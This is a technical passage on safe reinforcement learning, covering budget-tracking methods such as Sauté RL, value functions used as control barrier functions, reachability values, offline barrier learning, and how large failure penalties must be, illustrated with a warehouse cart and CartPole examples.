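Suppose the warehouse cart has a budget of 20 and incurs a cost of 10 for each step at speed 3 or more. The example ignores the edge of the dock for now and lets the cart start at any speed. Braking from speed 5 takes the cart through speeds 4 and 3, for a total cost of 20. Braking from speed 4 has a cost of 10, and braking from speed 3 has no cost. The barrier function for speed v and remaining budget z is therefore B(v, z) = z − 10 · max(0, v − 3).

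| Speed | Budget needed | 20 left | 10 left | 0 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | 10 | safe | safe | irrecoverable |
| 5 | 20 | safe | irrecoverable | irrecoverable |

At speed 5, the cart is safe with 20 left in its budget and irrecoverable with 0 left, although it has not exceeded the budget in either case. The function also shows which actions are still safe. At speed 3 with 10 left, staying at 3 and speeding up to 4 both use the last 10, but staying gives B = 0 and speeding up gives B = −10. To certify that the cart also avoids the edge, one can take the smaller of this function and the earlier one, x − v(v − 1)/2, because full braking leaves both unchanged.

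When the motion is random, k(s) has to cover the worst possible outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* gives a recursion for the case where each step does 0 or 1 units of damage. The budget needed for an action a in state s is

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)],

and k(s) is the smallest k(s, a) over the available actions.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) instead uses the lowest *expected* discounted cost from a state, V(s), estimated from recorded data. The agent may take an action only if the expected discounted cost of taking it, and then acting to minimise cost, is within the remaining budget z. In a deterministic system, this rule keeps the agent in the region where V(s) ≤ z. An allowed action with cost c that leads to state s′ satisfies c + γV(s′) ≤ z, so V(s′) is at most (z − c)/γ, which is the remaining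 budget at the next step.

This argument fails when transitions are random. Suppose an action with no immediate cost leads with equal probability to a state with no further cost or to one where the agent can't avoid a cost of 20. With 10 left in the budget and no discounting, the action is allowed, but half the time the agent will go over budget by 10. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity for random systems to try to keep the expected cost within budget, although a single trajectory can still exceed the budget.

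### Thresholds on signed reward

The proof for z requires costs that are never negative. Rewards can have either sign, so a running total below the threshold may later reach it, and only the final total decides the label. A rule that the total must never be below the threshold would fail even for the cart, whose reward of 1 per metre is never negative. Every trajectory starts with a total of 0, below the threshold of 6, so the rule would label them all unsafe.

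Whether the total can recover depends on the time left. A cart at rest with a total of 3 can reach 6 in two steps, by moving 1 metre and then 2, but not in one step. The state must therefore include the number of steps left, n, as well as y, the running total minus the threshold. The unsafe set contains only states with n = 0 and y < 0. A suitable barrier function is B(s, y, n) = y + m(s, n), where m is the most reward the agent can guarantee in n steps. For the five-step crawl with speeds 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, B is 2 after the third step and −2 after the fourth, so the fourth step made the unsafe label unavoidable.

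Leaving out the time is less harmful when there are only costs. An agent that can stay within budget forever can also do so in a short episode, so ignoring when the episode ends only makes it more careful than necessary. With signed reward, ignoring the end can make a trajectory look recoverable when it isn't. This problem doesn't arise if the task never ends and rewards are discounted, because the time left is then always the same. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) uses a rescaled running total of this kind, called the stock, for both rewards and costs.

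If every trajectory has the same length T, the earlier conversion between the return rule and the cost rule applies. Each step's cost is r minus its reward, where r is the largest possible reward, so costs are never negative. The budget is Tr − θ, which accounts for the length of the episode. For the cart's five-step trajectories from rest, r is 5 and the budget is 25 − 6 = 19. The crawl has a total cost of 22, which is over the budget, and the late sprint has a total cost of 15, which is within it.

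*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) covers tasks without an end and adds the accumulated shortfall against the constraint to the state. This shortfall can shrink as well as grow, because the constraint signal is positive when the agent does better than required and negative when it does worse. Each step's reward includes a bonus if the shortfall shrinks and a penalty if it grows. These terms cancel over the run, leaving only a penalty on the final shortfall. With high probability, the shortfall after T steps grows no faster than about √T, so the average shortfall per step tends to zero. The guarantee covers only the long run, so the total may be over the limit at any particular moment.

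### Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues brought budget tracking into deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks as policies, with a method called Sauté RL (from "safety augmented"). They trace the idea to a 2005 control theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski, who assumed known equations of motion. Sauté RL needs only an environment that returns a cost at each step. A software wrapper around the environment adds the remaining budget, z, to the agent's observations and replaces the reward with a fixed penalty whenever z is negative. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy.

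Sootla and colleagues prove that when the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected objective keeps the trajectory within budget with probability 1. They also prove that the optimal values for finite penalties converge to those for the infinite penalty as the penalty grows. Training uses a finite penalty and produces an approximately optimal network at best, so these proofs do not guarantee that the trained policy stays within budget.

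They compared their method with plain trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard training algorithm, and with two versions that limit the average cost. Lagrangian TRPO adjusts a penalty weight during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the limit into each update. The table gives results recorded during training for a robot arm with a budget of 10 and a simulated point robot with a budget of 20. Higher task scores are better.

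| Method | Arm: mean cost | Arm: 99th percentile | Arm: task score | Point: mean cost | Point: 99th percentile | Point: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 18.15 | 19.36 | −60.85 | 16.18 | 55.08 | 2.89 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | −60.88 | 17.92 | 58.04 | 2.93 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 | 14.85 | −61.15 | 19.21 | 55.05 | 2.96 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 9.12 | −61.35 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.77 |

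Only Sauté TRPO had a 99th percentile cost within the budget, and it had the lowest task score on both tasks. The comparison on the point robot is somewhat unfair to the other methods, because plain TRPO already had an average cost below 20. The methods that limit the average therefore had nothing to correct, even though at least a tenth of the trajectories had a cost of 52 or more. At most 1 percent of Sauté TRPO's trajectories had any cost, so those must have averaged at least 19, and Sootla and colleagues report that a few exceeded the budget.

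They also tested finished policies on a pendulum task with a budget of 30, using 100 trajectories from each of five training runs. The Sauté versions of three algorithms never exceeded the budget, and Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability 1. The evidence is weaker than that, because 500 trajectories without a violation are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an average violation probability of up to 0.6 percent for each algorithm.

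Removing z from the observations while keeping the penalty made the double pendulum policy spend much less of its budget and perform worse, presumably because it could not tell how much was left. The change made little difference on the single pendulum, because all trajectories started in nearly the same position and had similar values of z at the same time.

Since the budget is only the starting value of z, an engineer can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 worked about as well at 40 or 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except that some trajectories exceeded the limit. Drawing the budget at random between 5 and 100 during training reduced these failures.

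Later methods change the budget or the penalty. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Simmer, a successor to Sauté that also varies the budget on a schedule during training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, a version of their agent that limited only the average cost often went over budget, sometimes to more than twice the limit. Limiting the expected excess almost eliminated these overruns and reduced the return by a fairly small amount. Their agent outperformed every baseline on all 16 navigation tasks and matched or outperformed the baselines on six speed-limit tasks.

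### Learning the barrier separately from the reward

Sauté RL learns about safety and reward through a single value function. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) separate the two in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. They first consider policies that must avoid all damage with probability 1, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Each step returns a damage signal of 0 or 1, and they add log(1 − damage) to the reward. The added term is 0 for a harmless step and −∞ for a damaging one.

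Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, including the added terms. Let B(s, a) be the expected sum of the added terms alone. Castellano and colleagues prove that

Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s, a).

The equation holds because B is 0 if the policy risks no damage, and both sides are −∞ if there is any risk of damage. An agent can therefore learn B from the damage signals, without using the rewards, and set Q to −∞ wherever B is −∞.

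The best achievable B for a state-action pair is 0 if some policy can avoid all later damage with certainty, and −∞ otherwise. Maximizing it over actions in each state gives a control barrier function with two values. Its barrier region is the largest possible, which Wang and colleagues call the maximal safe set.

To find this function, the learner starts with B = 0 everywhere and repeatedly tries a random pair that it has not yet marked as unsafe. It marks the pair if the step causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. The marks spread backwards from the damage to the irrecoverable states before it. The learner never marks a safe pair, because a safe pair never causes damage or leads to a state without a safe action.

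Suppose there are P state-action pairs and every possible transition has probability at least ρ. The expected number of tries until the learner has marked all unsafe pairs is at most

(L + 1) · (P/ρ) · ln(P + 1),

where L is the lag, roughly the longest delay before the damage from an unsafe action can show up. With 100 states, 4 actions, ρ = 0.1 and L = 3, the bound is about 96,000 tries. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose.

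The same number bounds the expected exposure, which counts every time the learner tries an unsafe pair, whether or not damage follows. A longer lag raises both bounds because the marks take more stages to reach the action responsible, and the learner may repeat that action in the meantime.

One damaging step is conclusive only because the tolerance for damage is zero. If some probability of damage is acceptable, the learner needs a statistical test, and detecting unsafe actions faster means rejecting more safe ones. Castellano and colleagues analyse this trade-off for single-step choices. Suppose an action is unsafe if it causes damage more than 10 percent of the time and clearly safe if it causes damage at most 5 percent of the time. By their bound, detecting an unsafe action takes at most about 146 tries on average if the test may reject 5 percent of the clearly safe actions, and about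 224 if it may reject only 1 percent.

The learner also can't tell when it has finished just from knowing that the expected time is finite. An unmarked pair may be safe, or it may be unsafe with damage that hasn't shown up yet, so stopping too early leaves unsafe pairs in the barrier region. In the example with 100 states, 99 percent confidence requires about 540,000 tries under the paper's bound, and computing that number requires knowing ρ and L.

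For a positive budget, one can add the unspent budget to the state and count only overspending as damage. The learner then has to cover every state-action pair at every budget level. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* avoids this by learning k(s, a), a single number per pair that is valid for every budget, since an action that is safe with some budget left is also safe with more. Computing k requires knowing which transitions and damage outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. In the same example, if each possible outcome has probability at least 0.1, 159 tries per pair, or 63,600 in total, are enough for 99 percent confidence.

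Castellano and colleagues tested a simulated robot in a walled square with an obstacle. They first learned the barrier, then trained an agent that used only actions still marked safe. It reached its goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training, while an ordinary agent succeeded in 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. This comparison leaves out the two million episodes needed to learn the barrier. Learning it first makes more sense if the same barrier can be used for several tasks.

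### The price of the extra variable

With a budget of 20 and a cost of 10 per violation, z has only three values within the budget, but if costs are arbitrary, the number of possible totals can double at every step. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding even an approximately optimal policy under such a budget is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. If the policy may exceed the budget slightly and single costs are not too large, rounding the accumulated costs makes the problem efficiently solvable.

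Yu and colleagues also round their running total. For 10,000 steps, their grid has about 4 million values for each physical state. The grid takes more computation but no extra data about the environment, because the rule for updating the total is known. For a neural network, the budget is one more input, though Sootla and colleagues warn that the larger state space may require more training data. The machine must also measure its own costs in operation to keep z up to date.

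The policy may also use the whole budget, because the objective does not penalize harm within it. On the double pendulum, with a budget of 40 and penalties from 0 to 100,000, Sauté TRPO's average cost was about 38, and its 95th percentile was between 39.4 and 39.7. A policy this close to the limit has little margin if the real machine behaves differently from the simulator. An engineer who can accept a cost of at most 40 should train with a smaller budget.

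## Cutting a value function to obtain a barrier function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, which gives each state the expected return from that state onward. A barrier function also gives each state a number, so one might subtract a threshold R from the value function and use the result as the barrier function, instead of searching for one separately. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) prove in *Your Value Function is a Control Barrier Function* that this works for one particular reward.

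### A reward that counts safe steps

The engineer first specifies the unsafe states. Every step then pays 1, except that a step into an unsafe state pays 0 and ends the episode. The return depends only on how long the agent survives. An agent that takes n safe steps before it fails gets

1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

Tan and colleagues assume that the motion is deterministic and that irrecoverable states fail soon. There must be a number H such that from any irrecoverable state the agent enters an unsafe one within H steps, whatever it does. Let V* be the value function of the best policy. Its values are as follows:

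- In an unsafe state, V* is 0, because the episode is over.
- In an irrecoverable state, V* is at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), because the agent survives for fewer than H steps.
- In every other state, some policy avoids failure forever, so V* is the sum of the endless series, 1/(1 − γ).

No state has a value strictly between the last two numbers. By the theorem, any threshold R in this gap, or equal to 1/(1 − γ), makes h = V* − R a control barrier function. The proof first shows that h is negative in unsafe states, where it equals −R. If h is at least 0 in some state, V* is higher there than in any irrecoverable state, so the state is safe. Some action then leads to another safe state, where V* is again 1/(1 − γ), so h is unchanged.

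For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the gap runs from about 9.56 to 100. Tan and colleagues use a threshold of R = 50, which also works for systems that fail more slowly, as long as every irrecoverable state leads to failure within 68 steps. The discounted return is 49.5 for 68 safe steps and 50.02 for 69.

Cutting V* at R is the same as applying the return rule to the best trajectory from each state. With R = 50, that trajectory is "safe" if it lasts at least 69 steps. Concluding from 69 safe steps that the agent can survive forever requires the assumption about H.

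The warehouse cart shows why the assumption matters. If its top speed is 5, an irrecoverable cart goes over the edge within four steps, and any R between 3.94 and 100 gives exactly the barrier region found by hand, where x − v(v − 1)/2 is at least 0. Without a top speed, no H exists. For example, a cart at speed 71 with 2,484 metres left is irrecoverable because it needs 2,485 metres to stop, but with full braking it doesn't go over the edge until the 70th step. Its V* is 50.02, so a threshold of 50 wrongly puts it in the barrier region.

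### How much error the theorem allows

In practice, the agent only has a learned value function V. Suppose V is within ε of V* in every state. The threshold then has to stay at least ε away from both ends of the gap, which is possible only if

ε < γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)),

or half the width of the gap. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this is about 45.2. Tan and colleagues give 47 and call the bound very permissive, but 47 doesn't follow from it. With an error of 47, R would have to be above 56.6 and at most 53. (The formula printed in their example has 1 − γᴴ in place of γᴴ, which would give 4.8.)

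Even 45 is generous only for the weakest version of the barrier condition. Tan and colleagues require that some action keep h at the next state at or above (1 − α)h, so α is the largest share of its value that h may lose in one step. With α = 1, h only has to remain at least 0, which is enough for safety. A smaller α also makes the approach to the boundary gradual. Their proof needs

α ≥ 2ε / (1/(1 − γ) + ε − R).

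The experiments use R = 50 and α = 0.1, which allow an error of at most about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. This limit applies to every state, including those the agent never visits in training, and checking it directly requires knowing V*.

### Validity and coverage on CartPole

Tan and colleagues therefore tested learned barriers by sampling. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action, for 2 million steps on CartPole. In this version of the task, a state is unsafe if the cart is 2.4 units or more from the centre or the pole leans by 12 degrees or more.

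The experiments tested three changes to the standard training. The first bounds the network's output with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, so that V lies between 0 and 100. The second, supervision, samples unsafe states directly and trains the network to output 0 there. The third starts episodes from more varied states. Five settings used different combinations of these changes, and each was run with five random seeds.

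The table compares three settings, all with varied starting states, by validity and coverage. Validity is the share of sampled states in which h meets both barrier conditions: h is negative if the state is unsafe, and if h is at least 0, some action keeps it from falling by more than 10 percent. Coverage is the share of sampled states in which h is at least 0. It is needed because a function that is negative everywhere has perfect validity but an empty barrier region.

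| Network | Return | Validity | Coverage | Steps survived with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 0.476 | 0.767 | 9.4 |
| Bounded | 500 | 0.752 | 0.477 | 21.3 |
| Supervised | 465 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 21.3 |

The plain network's policy had a return of 493 out of a possible 500, but its barrier broke a condition in more than half of the sampled states. All of these states lie in the barrier region, because a state can break a condition only if h is at least 0. If both measures used the same sample, the plain network's barrier broke a condition in about 68 percent of its region, compared with about 52 percent for the bounded network.

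Networks with both bounding and supervision reached a validity of about 100 percent. Their coverage was lower, as expected, because a valid barrier region can't be larger than the set of truly safe states. Varying the starting states increased coverage.

The last column of the table comes from a test in which an agent chose actions at random and a filter replaced any action whose estimated return was below R with the action the network rated highest. With the plain network as the filter, the pole stayed up for about nine steps on average, although the same network's own policy balanced it for 493. The bounded and supervised network was the best filter, but some of its episodes still ended in failure. Tan and colleagues attribute these failures to validity being estimated from samples, which can miss faulty states.

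### Why return does not reveal a faulty barrier

A policy with a return of 500 has kept the pole up for 500 steps, nearly all of them close to upright. But the barrier function has to be correct at every state, and most of the difficult states are far from that trajectory. The episode ends at the first unsafe state, so the agent never reaches states deeper in the unsafe region, and the network's output there is an extrapolation. Supervision addresses this problem.

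The policy also depends only on which action has the highest value, while the barrier depends on the values themselves. Adding 60 to every estimate would leave the policy and its return unchanged, but all unsafe states would then have a value of 60 and lie in the barrier region for R = 50.

The temporal-difference error, the usual measure of training progress, is hardly better at detecting this. It compares V in one state with the reward plus γ times V in the next state. If V is too high by 60 everywhere and γ = 0.99, the error is only 0.6 at any step that does not end the episode, since 60 − 0.99 × 60 = 0.6. Tan and colleagues report average errors of 2.43 for the plain network and 2.09 for the bounded one, so an offset of 60 could easily go unnoticed.

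The validity scores for the bounded and unbounded networks come from somewhat different tests. For the bounded networks, Tan and colleagues use the raw output before the sigmoid as h, because it is positive exactly when V is above 50. They argue that this change of scale preserves the barrier condition, but their argument covers only steps on which h rises. When V falls from 95 to 90.5, V − 50 falls by 10 percent, but the raw output falls by 23 percent. The change of scale preserves the barrier region and its invariance, but not the 10 percent limit on how much h can fall in a step. A state can also fail either test without being dangerous.

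### Task rewards and random motion

The proof works because this reward gives every safe state the same value, which a task reward does not do. Suppose the warehouse cart earns a reward of 1 per metre, and nothing for the step that takes it over the edge. At rest at the edge, in state (0, 0), the cart is safe but can earn no more reward, so V* is 0. At (2, 3), it is irrecoverable but can still roll 2 metres before it fails, so V* is 2. Any threshold on V* low enough to include the safe state also includes the irrecoverable one.

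Part of the theorem still holds if every safe step has a positive reward. Suppose these rewards lie between a and b, with a > 0. Safe states then have a value of at least a/(1 − γ) and irrecoverable states a value of at most b(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), so a gap remains if a > b(1 − γᴴ). For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the smallest reward for a safe step must be more than 9.6 percent of the largest. Many tasks give no reward until the agent reaches a goal, so a = 0. A large enough penalty for failure can widen the gap. Tan and colleagues suggest leaving the task reward unchanged and training a second value function on the reward that counts safe steps.

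Random transitions also close the gap between the values of safe and unsafe states. Suppose the best action in some state fails immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise leads to permanent safety. At γ = 0.99, V* is 60 there, so a threshold of 50 would label the state safe. Setting the threshold R to exactly 100 would exclude every state with any risk of failure, but it would leave no room for error in V.

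*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the result for random systems with a fixed policy. A supermartingale is a function that does not increase in expectation. Let the reward be 1 in a target set and 0 elsewhere, and suppose the policy always reaches the target within some bounded expected time. The paper proves that W = 1/(1 − γ) − V then falls by at least a fixed amount per step, in expectation, until the system reaches the target. Since W is never negative, the system must keep returning to the target. With a suitable reward, the same construction covers requirements such as "reach zone b and never enter a hole".

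They checked it on a 20-by-20 grid where a move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time. For each of eight requirements, they computed exact value functions for one policy that meets the requirement with certainty and one that does not. The value functions always produced a valid certificate for the policies that meet the requirement with certainty and never for the others, even when the policy met the requirement with 83 percent probability.

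The value function adds little to the safety proof, because the theorem already assumes forward invariance, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves. On the grid, Abate and colleagues found such a set by listing every state that the policy could reach. Checking whether any of those states was a hole would have settled the safety question without a value function. The value function adds a proof that the agent makes progress towards its goal. Abate and colleagues leave learned value functions, which would contain errors, to future work.

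### Keeping the worst moment

The main alternative to a sum is to record the worst moment of a trajectory. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes which states a system can be kept out of. The engineer supplies a margin l(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative exactly in the unsafe states. The value of a state, V_s, is the largest minimum margin that the agent can achieve over all future time. In discrete time it satisfies

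V_s(s) = min { l(s), max over a of V_s(s′) },

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one after the best action.

The threshold is now 0, and nobody has to choose it. Some policy keeps the margin at or above 0 forever exactly when V_s is at least 0, so the region where this holds is the largest possible barrier region. V_s is itself a control barrier function, because the equation guarantees that some action keeps V_s from decreasing. Unlike a sum, V_s doesn't let harmless moments offset a disaster.

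For the cart, take the distance to the edge as the margin, l = x. The best policy is full braking, and the smallest distance is the one at which the cart stops, so V_s(x, v) = x − v(v − 1)/2. This is the barrier function found by hand. Unlike the value that counts safe steps, it also shows how much room is left:

| State (x, v) | Value counting safe steps, γ = 0.99 | Worst-moment value |
|---|---|---|
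| (12, 0) | 100 | 12 |
| (5, 2) | 100 | 4 |
| (1, 2) | 100 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 1 | −1 |

At (1, 2), one step without braking sends the cart over the edge, but counting safe steps gives this state the same value as a cart at rest 12 metres away.

A minimum can't express a budget by itself, because the harm depends on the total cost. But if the state includes the remaining budget z, and z serves as the margin, the best achievable value is the earlier barrier function z − k(s), which is the budget left after the unavoidable costs.

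For systems with known equations, engineers can solve for V_s numerically on a grid, but Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six state variables. Larger systems need a learned approximation, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates need not converge to V_s, because the equation has other solutions. Any constant below all the margins satisfies it, for example. The standard remedy is to add a discount:

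V_s(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min { l(s), max over a of V_s(s′) }.

This equation has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted value. For any smaller γ, the present margin contributes directly to the value, and Wang and colleagues warn that a discounted value need not be a barrier function. For example, a cart at speed 11 with 54 metres left needs one more metre to stop, so its undiscounted value is −1. At γ = 0.99, its discounted value is about +1.15, because the distance still ahead outweighs the fall at the end. At γ = 0.999, the value is about −0.78, which has the right sign.

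Discounting is less of a problem when the value is a count of safe steps. A smaller γ narrows the gap between the values of safe and unsafe states but never closes it, so some threshold always separates them exactly. The worst-moment value has a natural threshold, but that threshold is exact only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

### Learning a barrier from recorded data

Learning either kind of value function normally requires the agent to fail many times. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a worst-moment barrier from recorded trajectories alone. It builds on *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), which combined reachability with control barrier functions because controllers based on reachability alone can be too cautious or switch abruptly between extreme actions.

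The maximum over actions is a problem with recorded data because a network can assign a high value to an action that nobody tried, and no record exists to correct it. Tayal and colleagues therefore drop the maximum and use only the recorded next state. On its own, this change would produce a barrier function that reflects the behavior of whoever generated the data. For example, a state from which careless drivers usually crashed would count as unsafe, even if braking would have prevented the crash.

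To correct for this, they train the network with an expectile loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Suppose half the recorded continuations from a state lead to a value of 1 and half to −1. Ordinary regression would estimate 0. An expectile parameter of 0.9 makes underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, which raises the estimate to 0.8. That is reasonable if the driver's choice of action caused the difference, but far too optimistic if the same action led to both outcomes by chance. Tayal and colleagues justify favouring the best outcomes for deterministic motion, and they use the expectile instead of the single best outcome to limit the effect of noise.

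When the system runs, a filter takes the action proposed by another controller and finds the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition. This calculation requires a model of the motion, also learned from the recordings. The barrier's training does not use this model, because the model could generate transitions unlike any in the data.

The first test used a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a fixed obstacle, over 500 episodes and five random seeds. The proposed actions came from behaviour cloning, which imitates the recordings. In the table, COptiDICE limits the expected cost, CCBF is an earlier method for learning barriers from recordings, and FISOR first estimates the region where safety is possible and then optimises the reward.

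| Method | Safe episodes (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 48.92 | 20.45 |
| COptiDICE | 68.91 | 15.33 |
| Behaviour cloning with CCBF | 93.56 | 49.66 |
| FISOR | 95.78 | 52.33 |
| Behaviour cloning with V-OCBF | 98.28 | 54.93 |
| V-OCBF, true model in the filter | 99.52 | 55.91 |
| Barrier trained through the learned model | 94.64 | 46.40 |

V-OCBF reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 51 percent to 1.7 percent without any new trial runs, and it earned the highest reward among the methods without access to the true model. The last two rows support using the learned model only in the filter. Using the true model in the filter instead gained 1.2 percentage points, while training the barrier through the learned model lost 3.6.

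Tayal and colleagues also tested five simulated walking and swimming robots that had to stay below a speed limit. V-OCBF had the lowest violation rate on all five. The earlier barrier methods did much worse on these robots, which have many more state variables than the vehicle.

They prove that the barrier region is invariant only if the barrier and its rates of change are exact, and they say that the learned barrier is not a verified certificate.

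## How large a penalty must be to separate safe from unsafe

Engineers often combine reward and cost into one signal by subtracting a penalty from the task reward whenever something harmful happens. They can then label trajectories as safe or unsafe by setting a threshold on the return, but whether the labels are right depends on how large the penalty is compared with the task reward.

### The separation condition

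Suppose the task rewards of a trajectory always add up to something between A and B, and every unsafe trajectory loses a fixed penalty P. Without discounting, safe trajectories have returns between A and B, and unsafe ones have returns between A − P and B − P. One threshold can sort them all if the best unsafe return is below the worst safe return:

B − P < A, or P > B − A.

Any threshold above B − P and no higher than A then labels every trajectory correctly. If the penalty is B − A or less, an unsafe trajectory that earns B returns at least as much as a safe one that earns A, so no threshold labels both correctly. An engineer who knows the lowest task total of any safe trajectory and the highest of any unsafe one can use them in place of A and B, which may allow a smaller penalty.

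If each unsafe step incurs a penalty P, then P must exceed B − A, because some trajectories may have only one unsafe step. The condition is the same if trajectories with up to d unsafe steps count as safe, because the worst safe trajectory then returns A − dP and the best unsafe one returns B − (d + 1)P. When costs can take any value, a trajectory can exceed its budget by an arbitrarily small amount, so no finite penalty per unit of cost is enough unless A = B.

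Discounting makes the condition harder to meet. At γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 500 counts for less than 1 percent of its size, so the penalty would have to be about 150 times the range of the discounted task totals. The engineer also has to know that range, which is a problem when the reward scale comes from human judgements.

The cart-pole reward of Singh and Easwaran is far from meeting the condition. It adds 1 per step for balancing and subtracts 5 for each step in an unsafe position. If an episode lasts at most 500 steps, a run that balances for all 500 but spends 50 of them in an unsafe position returns 500 − 250 = 250. A run that never enters an unsafe position but drops the pole at step 250 also returns 250. No threshold on this return can separate the two runs, whereas the separate cost that PAS uses is 250 for the first and 0 for the second, before discounting.

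A run with a single unsafe step can return 495, more than most safe runs that drop the pole. If the shortest safe run lasts 10 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 490 per unsafe step to guarantee that every unsafe run returns less than every safe run. The actual penalty is 5, about a hundredth of that, so only runs with at least 99 unsafe steps are certain to return less than all safe ones.

### Making the best policy safe

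Training only requires the best policy to be safe, so the best unsafe return only has to be below the best safe return. Ranking every safe trajectory above every unsafe one would require it to be below the worst safe return. In cart-pole, any positive penalty is enough for training if the agent can balance for 500 steps without entering an unsafe position.

The warehouse cart has a different threshold for each requirement. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per metre, including during the step that takes it over the edge, and "unsafe" again means going over the edge. If the cart starts from rest 12 metres from the edge, a safe run earns between 0 and 12, and an unsafe run earns between 13 and 17 before the penalty.

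| Run | No penalty | P = 3 | P = 10 | P = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops exactly at the edge | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Goes over at speed 1 | 13 | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| Goes over at speed 5 | 17 | 14 | 7 | −3 |

The best policy is safe once the penalty exceeds 17 − 12 = 5, but separating every safe run from every unsafe one requires a penalty above 17. At P = 10, an agent that maximises its return stops at the edge, yet every run that goes over the edge has a higher return than a parked cart. A penalty that works well in training may therefore give wrong labels, particularly for runs recorded early in training, when the policy was poor.

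### Finite penalties in deterministic systems

The table ignores discounting, which matters because failure may come many steps after the action that made it unavoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient penalty under the assumptions that Tan and colleagues later used: deterministic motion, and failure within H steps of any irrecoverable state. After a failure, the agent receives −M at every step forever. In the best case, an irrecoverable state pays the largest reward, r_max, for H steps and −M from then on. In the worst case, a safe state pays the smallest reward, r_min, forever. The second is worth more than the first if

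M > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With M = 0, this becomes the condition from the previous section on how far apart the rewards for safe steps may be.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the best policy always takes safe actions, but their proof omits one time step. The action that leads to the irrecoverable state can itself earn r_max, before the H steps begin. For example, when γ = 0.5 and H = 1, M = 1.1 satisfies the formula, yet a reckless agent that earns 1 twice and then fails has a return of 0.95, while a safe agent that earns 0 forever has a return of 0. Replacing H with H + 1 corrects this. The difference is small for typical values. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, M rises from 0.106 to 0.117, which is equivalent to a one-time penalty of about 11.7.

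Their algorithm, SMBPO, learns several models of the motion and uses them to generate short imagined trajectories, 10 steps long in the experiments. After each episode it recomputes M from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far, so M may be too small until the agent has seen the full range of rewards. The theory requires the worst prediction among the models, but Thomas and colleagues used the average because it worked better, probably because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. On four simulated walking and running robots, SMBPO had fewer violations than several model-free safe methods and earned similar returns. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument to recorded data and uses it to determine how low the estimated values of unsafe actions must be.

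Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give a more general result for a single penalty P at the moment of failure. They also assume deterministic motion and a longest time T from an irrecoverable state to failure. In discrete time, their sufficient penalty is anything above

P* = [r_U (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (q_U − q_S)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ.

Here r_U is the largest reward available in unsafe or irrecoverable states, and V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy in any safe state. In the middle term, which covers the step that Thomas and colleagues left out, q_S is the smallest reward for an action that leads to a safe state, and q_U is the largest reward for any other action.

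When the penalty exceeds P*, every optimal policy is safe and achieves the highest return of any safe policy. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the values of safe states, because an optimal agent that starts in one never incurs it. The values of irrecoverable states keep falling, so a large enough penalty leaves a gap between the two groups. Any value threshold in that gap selects exactly the safe states. The penalised return can therefore separate *states* when it is calculated under the best policy, even though it may not separate recorded trajectories.

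Because of the division by γᵀ, slower failures require larger penalties. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 12.7 is enough if failure comes within 10 steps. It rises to 177 for 100 steps and about 15,300 for 500. If an engineer can identify an earlier state from which failure is certain, penalising that state instead shortens the delay.

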